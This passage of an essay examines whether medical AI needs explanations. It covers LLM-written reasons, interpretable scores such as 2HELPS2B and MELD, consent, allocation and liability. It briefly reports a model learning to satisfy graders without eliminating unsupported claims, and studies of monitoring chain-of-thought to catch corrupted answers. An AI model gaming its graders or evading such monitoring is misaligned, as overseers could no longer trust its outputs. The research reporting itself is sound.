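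References only help if somebody reads them. Lack and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 1% of people who saw Google's AI summaries clicked through to a source. Software can do some of the checking. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes splitting a text into single statements and comparing each with a reference. The primer calls this "faithfulness", but it measures whether the sources support the text, not whether the text describes the model's calculation. Developers can also train models to base their reasons on evidence. *FaithMed* (2026) reports one such attempt but warns that a model may learn to satisfy the graders without eliminating unsupported claims.

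### Should clinicians see the reasons?

Lack and colleagues think developers should actively discourage asking models for reasons to show to users. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" imitate a person thinking, so readers may credit the system with understanding and defer to it. Even faithful text would not ensure that a doctor rejects a wrong answer. A doctor who knew exactly how far to trust the system would still have to combine its output with everything else she knows about the patient. Lack and colleagues agree with London that well-designed clinical studies should provide the grounds for using a tool. They would still have models produce chains of thought, which can improve accuracy and help with moderation, but would not show them to users.

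Their argument is strongest against text presented as a record of the model's thinking, but weaker against a plain list of findings with links to the patient's record, which doesn't need phrases like "I considered". The point about combining sources applies equally to a blood test, and nobody concludes that doctors shouldn't see the result. If the model gave no reasons, the doctor on the ward would also lose the pointer to the lactate, which she could have checked in a few seconds.

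Barez and colleagues would keep the reasoning visible for communication and monitoring, provided nobody treats it as sufficient evidence of how a model works. Linzmayer and Elhadad measured how much monitoring loses without it. They had a second language model look for answers that a misleading sentence had corrupted. With 5% of clean answers wrongly flagged, it caught 78% of the corrupted answers when it read gpt-oss-120b's chain of thought, but at most 32% when it read any model's visible response. The 78% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers wrote the monitor's instructions after studying the same data. The result supports giving hospitals and their software access to the full chain of thought more than it supports showing it to busy doctors.

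A language model's written reasons can persuade readers. In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), three doctors agreed with given diagnoses significantly more often after reading a language model's explanations, although between 5% and 30% of the explanations contained potential errors. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten lay people rate three models' answers to 30 patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, while the lay people rated all three models about equally well.

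In Xu and colleagues' melanoma task, an AI diagnosis with written reasons raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 when it was wrong. A diagnosis alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, adding reasons would help overall as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. It was right 83% of the time in the study, so the reasons helped on average, even though they made its mistakes more harmful. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

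A diagnosis with written reasons raised primary care physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, no more than a diagnosis alone did. But the reasons may have helped physicians recognize when they might be wrong, because their confidence matched their accuracy much better with the reasons than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08). This is a modest argument for showing reasons to doctors, but not to their patients. The instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, and more cautious text might have misled fewer people.

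### Validating an assistant with no fixed task

If written reasons cannot establish that an assistant is safe, the alternative, on the validation view, is to test it. London's conditions suit a system with a narrow task, such as grading photographs for diabetic retinopathy, but a general assistant might calculate a dose, interpret a rash and draft a discharge letter in one morning. Lack and colleagues warn against inferring broad competence from success at one task. A model that detects pneumonia well, for example, may do badly on rarer diseases or unusual cases.

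Testing every use separately would be a huge job. If a system makes no errors in 300 test cases, researchers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. Suppose an assistant handles 200 kinds of clinical question. Testing each kind to that standard would take 60,000 cases in total, each marked by an expert. An update could then make the results obsolete. Afolabi and colleagues' tests of ChatGPT-5 appeared in March 2026, the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.4. A hospital could ask its supplier to keep one version fixed during a trial, but that version might be outdated by the time the results came in.

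Many evaluations therefore grade what the assistant writes. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) compared answers to questions about glucose monitoring in diabetes. Raters who did not know the source gave the AI system's answers an average of 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians' answers 3.58, with the largest gap in empathy. They raised major safety concerns in 0.7% of ratings for both groups of answers. The ratings are useful evidence of the answers' quality, but they don't show whether patients who read the answers control their diabetes better.

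Other researchers test doctors and assistants together, just as a trial of a sepsis alarm should test doctors using the alarm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark that now includes a randomised study, had 101 physicians each work through six written cases, using conventional resources for two, GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for the other two. The physicians were not treating real patients, however.

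*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a study of 39,849 live patient visits to 106 clinicians at 15 Penda Health clinics in Kenya. It compared clinicians with and without an assistant called AI Consult. In a review by the language model GPT-4.1, the AI group had 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors. Physician reviewers found a smaller difference. Their judgement is safer to rely on, because a language model may favour records that another language model helped to shape. Patient safety reports contained no case in which the assistant's advice actively caused harm.

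A change in errors is easier to attribute to an assistant than a change in deaths, but it matters less to patients. The primer on evaluation methods describes this as a general problem for trials of language models, because outcomes such as mortality have many other causes. Even a randomised trial may need many patients to detect a small effect on deaths.

One way to meet London's conditions is to approve and test an assistant for a single job. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested assistants designed to help patients prepare for medical appointments. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the researchers used the Google Health app to randomly assign patients in the United States with upcoming appointments to one of two such assistants or to a chatbot with minimal instructions. Every group used a language model, so the comparison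 can show whether the special design helps patients prepare, but not whether they are better off than they would be without AI.

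## Can a model be both transparent and accurate enough?

Heat maps, SHAP scores and a language model's written reasons can all misdescribe how a black box reached its output. Inherently interpretable models avoid this problem, but many developers expect them to be less accurate. London was referring to that possible loss of accuracy when he wrote of a "lethal prejudice".

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on inherently interpretable models, and that these models are often no less accurate. Her claim about accuracy is strongest for structured data, meaning tables with columns such as age and blood pressure. On carefully prepared data of this kind, logistic regression and short lists of rules often do about as well as neural networks.

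Part of the argument comes from Rudin's experience helping to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading its models to find errors in the data and then correcting them. The normal heart rates entered as zero in the pneumonia records were this kind of error.

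Rudin also offers a conjecture about the "Rashomon set", which contains every model that predicts almost as well as the best one on a given set of data. If the set contains many different models, she thinks at least one of them is probably simple. A set like that would explain why very different algorithms often get similar scores on the same records. The conjecture gives less reason to expect an accurate simple model where one kind of model predicts far better than the rest.

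Rudin also points out that complicated models make clerical errors more likely. A commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending has more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin admits that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that companies earn less from a formula anyone can copy. Some uses may need a black box, though Rudin had not come across one. Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Hospitals could use those accuracy figures whether or not Rudin is right about the trade-off.

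### A seizure score worked by hand

Rudin helped develop 2HELPS2B, a score for the risk that a critically ill patient will have a seizure. Five of its six items come from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. According to *BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring*, the developers used machine learning on 5,427 recordings to produce the score.

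| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief bursts of fast rhythmic activity | 2 |
| Repeating discharges or slow rhythmic waves of certain kinds, such as on one side of the brain | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A previous seizure | 1 |

Scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 mean risks of 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%, and a score above 5 means a risk of more than 95%. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score)) reproduces these figures.

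Suppose a man in intensive care is unusually drowsy. His wife says he had a seizure last year (1 point), and his EEG shows repeating discharges on the left side (1 point) at 2.5 per second (1 point). His score is 3, so his risk is 50%. His wife then remembers that the doctors decided he had only fainted. His score drops to 2 and his risk to 27%. The score's guidance recommends 24 hours of EEG monitoring for anyone who scores 2 or more, so the correction doesn't change his care. His doctor can work this out in her head, which she could not do with the SHAP scores for the two sepsis alarms.

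To produce scores like this one, Rudin describes software that chooses whole-number points between −10 and 10 to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of items used)

Here n is the number of patients, bⱼ is the points for item j, xᵢⱼ is patient i's value for that item, and yᵢ is +1 if the patient had the outcome and −1 if not. The first part measures error, and it grows when the score strongly predicts the wrong outcome. The second adds a fixed penalty, λ, for every item in the score, so an item stays only if it reduces the error by more than λ. With 20 candidate items there are 21²⁰ possible scores, and the software has to rule out most of them without trying them.

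*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested 2HELPS2B on shorter recordings than those it was built for. Seizures followed 26 of the 218 recordings that scored 1, which matches the 12% risk the score predicts. Seizures also followed all five recordings that scored 4 or more, but five is too few to draw a firm conclusion.

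The points score is transparent, but it covers only what happens after a neurologist has read the EEG. The neurologist still does the difficult part, which is recognising a burst or a sharp wave.

### Accuracy on health records

*The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026), a review of clinical prediction studies, gives typical scores of 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.83 to 0.87 for gradient boosting, a black-box method that adds up many small decision trees. Neural networks for tabular data improve little on gradient boosting. According to the review, these figures come from studies of different diseases and patients, so comparisons on the same patients are more informative.

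*Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* covers 387,407 emergency visits. Two hours after patients arrived, an additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia predicted admission almost as well as gradient boosting. Logistic regression did much worse, with an AUC of 0.742. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) reports a larger gap between a transparent score and gradient boosting.

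Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026), in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, used the records of 50,356 heart transplant patients to predict death within a year. They trained models on operations up to 2016 and tested them on operations from 2020 to 2022, when 55% of patients were in intensive care before surgery, compared with 30% in the earlier period. Two additive models did as well as the best black-box model, but none of the models predicted well. The researchers suspect that the records leave out important biological and surgical factors, a problem that using a different model would not fix.

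Black boxes have a clearer advantage on some tasks that use long, detailed records. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reports results for a foundation model, a large network that learns general patterns from many patients' records and then adapts to particular tasks. The model was much better than logistic regression at predicting intensive care admission, long stays and readmission. But logistic regression was better on average than this model and the other black boxes at predicting six new diagnoses.

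| Prediction | Interpretable model (AUC) | Best black box (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Death within a year of a heart transplant | 0.647 | 0.646 |
| Admission from the emergency department | 0.817 | 0.821 |
| Falls in hospital | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Intensive care, long stay or readmission | 0.719 | 0.824 |
| Six new diagnoses | 0.749 | 0.719 |

Results on smaller data sets are also mixed. In *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026), logistic regression beat a gradient boosting model, or came within 0.004 of it, on six of nine clinical classification tasks. On the other three it was behind by about 0.05 to 0.06. For cancer, black boxes may give earlier warning. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) found that one foundation model predicted several cancers better three years ahead than gradient boosting did one year ahead. Gradient boosting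 is itself a black box, so this result suggests that a simple model may not be enough.

Interpretable models also vary widely in how much effort they take to read. One of the additive models for heart transplants had 42 terms, 20 of which combined two variables. An auditor could study them all in an afternoon, but a doctor could not do so during a ward round. Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can handle about seven items at once.

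Cutting a model to about ten terms or fewer can make it less accurate. Pigot and colleagues decided in advance that a simplified model had to keep more than 90% of the amount by which the original's AUC exceeded 0.5, so an original at 0.646 could fall to about 0.631. Their longer versions, with 9 to 30 terms, all met this limit. When they cut the five models to between 5 and 11 terms, none met it, and only two did after refitting.

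Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) found a smaller loss of accuracy from using simpler models in *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*. Their points scores for predicting death in intensive care, which Rudin helped develop, had AUCs of 0.844 with 10 variables, 0.859 with 15 and 0.864 with 40 on patients from other hospitals. An established score with 142 variables reached 0.873. On the original data, the most accurate model was still a black box with about a million parameters, while the points scores had at most 82.

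### Prototypes and concepts for images

A points score for individual pixels makes no sense for an X-ray, so Rudin's alternative for images is a prototype network. The network learns to pick out small parts of its training images that are typical of each class, such as the head or throat of a particular kind of sparrow. To classify a new image, it measures how closely parts of the image resemble these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. The user sees the matching parts of the image next to the prototypes.

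Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, but her example uses bird photographs. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues say interpretable models can solve even the most difficult computer vision benchmarks. This doesn't settle how such models compare with black boxes on X-rays, where the sign of disease may be a faint haze with no clear edge. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), Grote also considers interpretability by design the most promising remedy for opacity in medicine, and cites a prototype network for breast masses on mammograms.

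A concept bottleneck model works in a similar way but uses named findings. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained one on knee X-rays. It first estimated findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, then graded the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. It was about as accurate as an ordinary network, and a radiologist who disagreed about a bone spur could correct the estimate and get a new grade.

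The model calculates its answer from these concepts and prototypes, so they are faithful in a way that a heat map is not. But a black box still produces the estimates, and its "bone spur" may not be what a radiologist means by one. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a prototype network match a bird's head to a part of the picture with no head in it. The same year, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed that concept scores can carry hidden information. For example, a network might score bone spurs at 0.71 for one hospital's patients and 0.74 for another's, and the final step could use the difference to identify the hospital, even though both scores would look ordinary to a radiologist.

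A similar division of labour might work for language models. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that many fields no longer have Rudin's choice between a black box and an interpretable model, since "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Leonelli proposes using the language model only to extract facts from text and leaving the reasoning to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities. On the surgical ward, a language model could find the temperature and heart rate in the notes and pass them to a points score. The doctor could check both the facts and the sum. Leonelli admits that reliably translating language into the network's variables is still an unsolved problem, and illustrates the design with an example from welfare benefits rather than patient care.

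### Does restricting the choice cost accuracy?

Blackman and Veerapen think the accuracy dispute has a mathematical answer. Some explainable models may beat some black boxes, but explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model can at most equal the best model overall.

However, developers have to build a model from a limited number of patients, and a flexible model has more ways to fit chance patterns in their data. These invented AUCs show what can happen.

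| | Best possible | Found with 500 patients | Found with 500,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Additive model | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The black box has the higher ceiling, but a hospital with 500 patients would do better with the additive model.

Something like this happened in the heart transplant study, where Pigot and colleagues let one of their models use more combinations of variables and its accuracy rose on the training patients but not on later ones. Zhu and colleagues restricted some of their scores so that a rise in, for example, bilirubin (a waste product that builds up when the liver fails) could never lower the predicted risk. The restricted scores were more accurate than the unrestricted ones on patients from other hospitals. Very small studies cannot settle the matter, though. In *Explainable Boosting Machine in Sepsis Prediction Using Platelet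 Metabolomics*, an additive model scored 0.864 and gradient boosting 0.765, but with only 39 people the additive model's confidence interval ran from 0.736 to 1.

Blackman and Veerapen answer that developers can control overfitting without explanations, by holding back some of the data for testing. A developer who tried both models in the table on enough held-back patients would see that the additive one was better and choose it, even if free to use the black box. This is a good argument against banning black boxes outright, but it works only if the held-back patients resemble future ones. As Grote argues in a passage they quote, a model can do well on benchmark data by overfitting to it, and a constrained model may be more stable in a new setting. The restricted-choice argument also doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by ruling out black boxes, and for heart transplants the loss seems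 to be close to zero.

### Accuracy and what clinicians do with it

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) applies London's phrase to the opposite view, arguing that patients benefit only if clinicians act on a model's output. It cites research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, which is more common when the algorithm seems opaque.

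Suppose doctors at a clinic miss 30 cancers a year, and the clinic can buy one of two models to catch them. (The figures are invented.)

| | Black box | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers that the model flags | 24 | 20 |
| Share of these flags that doctors heed | 50% | 75% |
| Extra cancers found | 12 | 15 |

The interpretable model leads doctors to find three more cancers, even though it is less accurate. The black box would lead them to find more if they heeded over 62.5% of its flags, since 15 is 62.5% of 24. The clinic might get doctors to do so by showing them the black box's track record. The table leaves out false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 40 healthy patients and doctors heed those flags at the same rates as in the table, the interpretable model leads to 30 needless tests and the black box to 20.

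The answer therefore depends on whether doctors who can read a model heed the right flags. The trials of heat maps and written reasons described earlier didn't test this, because they used explanations of black boxes. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, lay people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output, but they followed it no more closely and were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Doctors might do better, since they know more about their patients than lay people know about flats, but the result is a reason not to take the 75% figure in the table for granted.

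Hatherley and colleagues add that designers have reason to respect clinicians' preference for interpretable models, even if it is only a prejudice, because a system has no benefit if nobody uses it. Some clinicians also care less about accuracy for certain tasks. Hatherley and colleagues quote a pathologist who said that a tool that marks suspicious areas "doesn't have to be very accurate", since the pathologist will look at them anyway. That is reasonable for false alarms, but less so for suspicious areas the tool fails to mark.

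They do not endorse a general preference for interpretable models, and they agree that black boxes could bring substantial benefits. A trial that randomly assigned clinics to one model or the other could satisfy both them and London.

### Mistaking a readable model for a causal one

London's warning that people may read causes into an interpretable model applies even to a good points-based score. In 2HELPS2B, a pattern that repeats more than twice per second adds a point. A doctor might conclude that slowing the pattern with a drug would prevent a seizure, but the score is no evidence of that, because the same brain injury could be causing both the fast pattern and the seizure.

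Researchers can also read too much into a transparent model. Kang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box AI*, praise logistic regression because its coefficients let clinicians "learn something about the underlying disease process". Coefficients sometimes do reflect the disease, but the low risk for asthma in the pneumonia records reflected hospital care instead. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for learning readable rules, warns users not to treat the rules as causal thresholds unless experts in the field have validated them.

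The danger is real, but hiding the model is a poor way to address it. A SHAP score for asthma can easily be misread in the same way, and showing only a risk figure would hide the pattern from the people who could recognise it as misleading. The scorecard could easily include a note that its points predict risk and do not recommend treatment.

### Looking inside the network

Another possibility is to work out what an accurate black box has learned. Pigot and colleagues do this for tabular data. They vary one or two inputs at a time, average the black box's output over many patients, and draw the result as a curve or surface. They then fit a new model to the patients' actual outcomes to select which curves and surfaces to keep and how much weight to give each. The new model replaces the black box, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent it. The method cannot capture effects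 that depend on three or more inputs together, and it doesn't work on images.

Other researchers study the network's internal activity directly. Some use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses this activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. They then try to name each feature by looking at which inputs activate it. *XNNTab* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into a neural network for tabular data, so that the network's predictions depend on the named features. It was more accurate than standard interpretable models on nearly all the data sets tested, and its accuracy was close to that of the best black boxes. But the data were general benchmarks, not patients' records.

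The approach would be most valuable for scans, where black-box models are hardest to replace. If researchers found a feature in a chest X-ray network that seemed to represent a chest tube, they could switch it off and see whether the network still detected a collapsed lung, which they can't do with a heat map. But a feature that responds to most chest tubes may also respond to monitor wires, so the name researchers give it could mislead a radiologist, just as a concept score can. For now, this research is more useful to developers looking for faults than to a hospital choosing a model.

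## Do patients and accountability require reasons for each decision?

Some arguments for explanation concern what doctors and hospitals owe their patients, so they would hold even if opaque models made fewer mistakes than any interpretable one. A patient has to agree to treatment, patients who compete for scarce care need a fair procedure, and someone has to answer for mistakes. Evidence of accuracy is relevant to these arguments only indirectly, because it shows how much requiring explanations would harm patients.

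### Consent

A patient's consent to an operation is valid only if she understands what she is agreeing to. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* that a doctor who relies on an AI system must likewise explain its underlying processes to the patient, much as doctors explain the core principles and risks of an MRI scan without going into every detail. They say a doctor can't do this with an opaque system, and that a patient who learned only later that the advice relied on one could justifiably demand an explanation the doctor couldn't give. *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings* (2025) goes further and calls explainability essential for any medical procedure, whatever the technology.

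Blackman and Veerapen collect the usual reply from several writers, which is that consent has required knowledge of risks and benefits but never of mechanisms. The leaflet in a packet of pills lists side effects, and patients agree to take lithium although nobody can tell them how it works. A patient whose doctor offers antibiotics after a sepsis flag needs to know how likely it is that she has sepsis, how the antibiotics may help or harm her, and what could happen if she waits. She is consenting to the drug, and its risks are the same however the model reached its figure.

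This reply is compatible with the minimum that Amann and colleagues set, which is that a doctor should be able to tell the patient what the system takes in, what it produces, and how it learned from examples. This is system-level transparency, and a doctor can provide it for a deep neural network. She might say that the system uses the patient's pulse, temperature and blood results to produce a risk figure, and that it learned from the records of 40,000 earlier patients.

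Their argument about patients' values is better. A system that ranks cancer treatments by expected survival may put first a treatment that a patient would refuse because she cares more about avoiding suffering. She can't notice the mismatch unless she knows that the ranking is based on survival. But the developer can state that once for the whole system, and the doctor can tell her which treatments would come first if comfort mattered most.

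Blackman and Veerapen also point out that doctors often diagnose a condition as idiopathic, meaning its cause is unknown, or reach a diagnosis by ruling out everything else. By one estimate they cite, as many as two in three patients have some symptom their doctors can't explain in biological terms. Blackman and Veerapen found no one in the literature who worries about whether such patients can consent to treatment, and they suspect a double standard.

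The comparison leaves out the grounds for a diagnosis, which doctors can often give even when they don't know the cause. They usually can't say what caused a patient's Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness of one side of the face, but they can explain how they diagnosed it, partly by ruling out a stroke and other conditions. A doctor can point out, for instance, that the patient can't raise the eyebrow on the weak side, which makes a stroke less likely. A bare risk score gives her neither a cause nor grounds. So the comparison shows that explanations needn't include a mechanism, but a patient can still reasonably want to know why her doctor thinks she has this condition and not another.

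A doctor can usually give the patient reasons for a decision herself. Blackman and Veerapen argue that a doctor who receives a treatment recommendation either has other evidence, and can explain her own reasoning to the patient, or has none, and could not have judged the system's explanation anyway. The second claim is too strong, since a doctor with no independent view of the best drug could still notice that the system had recommended it because of a penicillin allergy the patient doesn't have.

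Chan thinks explanations also help patients accept an upsetting diagnosis and persevere with a treatment that has side effects, and cites research in which patients whose doctors answered all their questions were more likely to keep to their treatment. A trial could test whether this holds for advice from a black box. Chan also appeals to dignity, arguing that a person who receives life-changing news deserves an answer to "How do you know?" That claim is harder to test. For most sepsis flags and suspicious scans, the doctor can find an answer in the patient's own results. But if a system predicts that a man who feels well and whose tests are normal will develop pancreatic cancer within three years, she can tell him only how often such predictions have come true. That might be enough for him to agree to a scan, but he could reasonably want more before letting a surgeon remove his pancreas.

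### When there is not enough care for everyone

Babic and colleagues would give up some accuracy for an interpretable model when dialysis machines are scarce, because a patient can't refuse to come second in a queue the way she can refuse a treatment. Suppose two people need the last machine and a model predicts that the first will live longer on it. The second person goes without it even if the prediction is correct. She might accept losing to a rule she could have endorsed before she fell ill, but it is hard to endorse a rule if nobody can state it.

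*“Just” accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) develops this into a general argument that justice depends on both outcomes and procedure. For outcomes, accuracy matters most, because a better prediction gets more benefit out of each machine or organ. For procedure, the paper draws on the philosopher Norman Daniels, who held that a fair process for rationing care needs public reasons and a way to challenge and revise decisions. An opaque model makes it hard to check that irrelevant facts played no part.

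Their example is the allocation of donated livers. For two decades, most countries gave priority to the patients most likely to die while waiting, as measured by a score called MELD. In its original form, it uses three blood measurements:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

INR rises as the blood clots more slowly, and creatinine rises as the kidneys fail. A man with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 2 has a score of 23. If the laboratory wrongly reported his creatinine as 1, his score would be 16, and he could wait much longer for a liver. He or his doctor could find the mistake and work out its effect with a pocket calculator.

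Britain's later system uses 28 variables, 21 about the patient and seven about the donor, to estimate how much a patient would gain from a particular liver. It is harder to follow, but each variable still has a weight that an expert can read. Neural networks can predict more accurately how long a transplanted liver will last, but nobody can report how much each variable counts. Developers can leave out a patient's occupation and address, yet a combination of medical entries may stand in for them. A patient who drops down the list because of such a combination could die without anyone knowing the reason for the lower ranking.

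Acting on this argument could lead to more deaths. In an invented example, 84 of every 100 liver recipients would be alive after five years if a neural network allocated the livers, compared with 81 if a readable score did. Choosing the readable score would mean three more deaths for every 100 transplants, and the people who died would also have had a claim to fairness.

Defenders of opaque tools reply that health services have never had to show the public how their tools work. One such reply, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, is that justice requires good reasons for decisions and opportunities to challenge them, and that institutions can provide both without an explainable tool. A transplant service could announce that it gives each liver to the compatible patient who is likely to gain the most years of life. It could also publish its reasons for using the network, release the results of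 tests on different groups of patients, and set up an appeals panel. Blackman and Veerapen add that keeping a person in charge of each allocation preserves the right of appeal, and they accept that a black box should not allocate care by itself.

Rueda and colleagues come close to accepting this. They call explainability indispensable to fair procedure, but they allow opaque systems in some circumstances. For example, if three livers are available for three compatible patients, every patient can receive one, and accuracy may matter more than explainability. When some patients must go without, Rueda and colleagues want hospitals to explain why they adopted the system and which ethical criteria guide the allocation, even if the hospitals can't explain the prediction itself.

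An appeals panel could correct the man's creatinine and run the black-box network again, and it could check whether equally ill patients from poorer districts ranked lower. But it could not tell him why he ranked below a woman whose results looked much like his. The person in charge of the allocation would also have little basis for departing from the ranking, so she might approve whatever the network produced. These seem to be good reasons to prefer a readable score if it saves nearly as many lives, but weak ones if it saves far fewer.

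If doctors withdraw life support because a system predicts death, the patient dies and the prediction counts as correct, so good test results can hide wrong predictions. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. They also note that families and doctors often come into conflict because the doctors haven't made clear whether further treatment would fail or would cost too much, and an opaque system may make such disputes worse. They still think greater accuracy can outweigh opacity, but they don't consider accuracy sufficient. If patients would rather have relatives speak for them than an AI system, even knowing that relatives predict their wishes less accurately, respect for those patients may rule out using the system.

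### The doctor who disagrees

The doctor on the surgical ward has to decide what to do about a sepsis flag when her patient seems to be recovering normally. Hildt writes that a black box leaves its users only the choice of whether to rely on it. Amann and colleagues fear that doctors in this position will practise "defensive medicine", following the system to avoid blame. The doctor would then be responsible for a decision she had not really made.

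But she has a third option, which is to look for more evidence. Suppose that in a year the model flags 100 patients whom an examining doctor considers well, and that 20 of them have sepsis. Repeating the examination and the blood tests within the hour would identify 18 of the 20, and would wrongly suggest sepsis in eight of the other 80. (These figures are invented.)

| What the doctor does | Patients with sepsis treated early | Patients treated needlessly |
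|---|---|---|
| Follows the flag | 20 | 80 |
| Overrides the flag | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats the tests, then decides | 18 | 8 |

Repeating the tests is the easiest choice to defend, and the clinician can make it without knowing the reasons for the model's flag. She needs to know only that such flags are right often enough to justify a blood test. Treating at once would be reasonable if an hour's delay were dangerous and the antibiotics nearly harmless. Overriding the flag would be reasonable if she knew something that wasn't in the model's input, for instance that the patient's pulse was fast because the patient had just climbed the stairs.

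The choice is harder, and reasons would be most valuable, when no test can settle the matter, as when a system advises against an operation that a surgeon thinks would help. Chan suggests that the surgeon consult a colleague. If both still disagree with the system, Chan thinks the surgeon may keep to her own judgement, since doctors have a duty to give their own professional advice, or may tell the patient about the disagreement and let him decide. Keeping to her own judgement would be difficult to justify if a study had shown that the system was usually right when surgeons disagreed with it. Letting the patient decide respects him, but he knows less than the surgeon, and without the system's reasons he can rely on little except its record and his trust in her.

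### Blame after a bad outcome

If a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the doctor was negligent. Blackman and Veerapen quote a legal argument that black boxes leave doctors defenceless. A doctor who followed an unexplained output might say that it seemed reasonable, but the patient's lawyer would answer that the injury proves it was not. A doctor who rejected a correct output would also struggle to defend her decision, because she could not say what was wrong with the system's reasoning.

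Blackman and Veerapen answer that good decisions sometimes have bad results, and that negligence depends on whether the doctor's way of deciding met the accepted standard of care. They compare black boxes with clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors use them, depart from them, and defend both choices. But guidelines usually state whom they apply to and why, which helps a doctor show that her patient was an exception. Still, the doctor on the ward could defend herself without the model's reasons if her notes recorded what she found, what she knew about the model's accuracy, and why she did or did not repeat the tests.

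A court may not want an explanation of the output either. According to another passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, expert witnesses would probably need the training data, the test results and the approval documents, and perhaps to test the system themselves. A heat map would be a poor substitute, since it may not show what the model relied on.

Much of the writing on malpractice and AI is legal argument, and it does not settle how exposed doctors are to liability. Amann and colleagues found no clear answer in American law on how far doctors must disclose their use of AI. They also cited the view that doctors may one day have to use certain tools to avoid being sued.

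In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors and judge doctors whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. Participants judged a doctor more favourably if she had accepted an AI system's advice to give the standard dose than if she had rejected it. Rejecting advice to give an unusual dose did not protect her in the same way. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues found that mock jurors sided against a radiologist more often if AI had flagged the abnormality the radiologist missed than if no AI had been used.

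These results make the worry about defensive medicine more credible, because they give doctors a reason to follow a system's advice regardless of whether it is good for the patient. But neither experiment compared explained advice with unexplained advice, so they don't show that explanations would reduce the pressure to follow it.

### What a patient needs to challenge a diagnosis

In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) start from the questions patients are likely to ask and argue that what counts as a good answer depends on what puzzles the patient. She may want to know how certain the diagnosis is before she makes a big decision. She may be surprised because her neighbour had the same symptoms but a different diagnosis. Or she may suspect that something has gone wrong.

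A patient surprised by her diagnosis needs a contrastive explanation, which tells her why she has this condition and not the one she expected. Doctors are used to giving these explanations because they reach a diagnosis by comparing possible causes. Ploug and Holm point out that most AI systems do not explicitly compare alternatives, and that even a system that gives some reasons for its choice often gives none for rejecting the other options.

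The table sorts some of their questions by what would answer them.

| The patient's question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| How good is the AI? | System-level transparency: test results |
| Is it racially biased? | System-level transparency: results for each group |
| Who developed it, and are there conflicts of interest? | System-level transparency: the developer and its interests |
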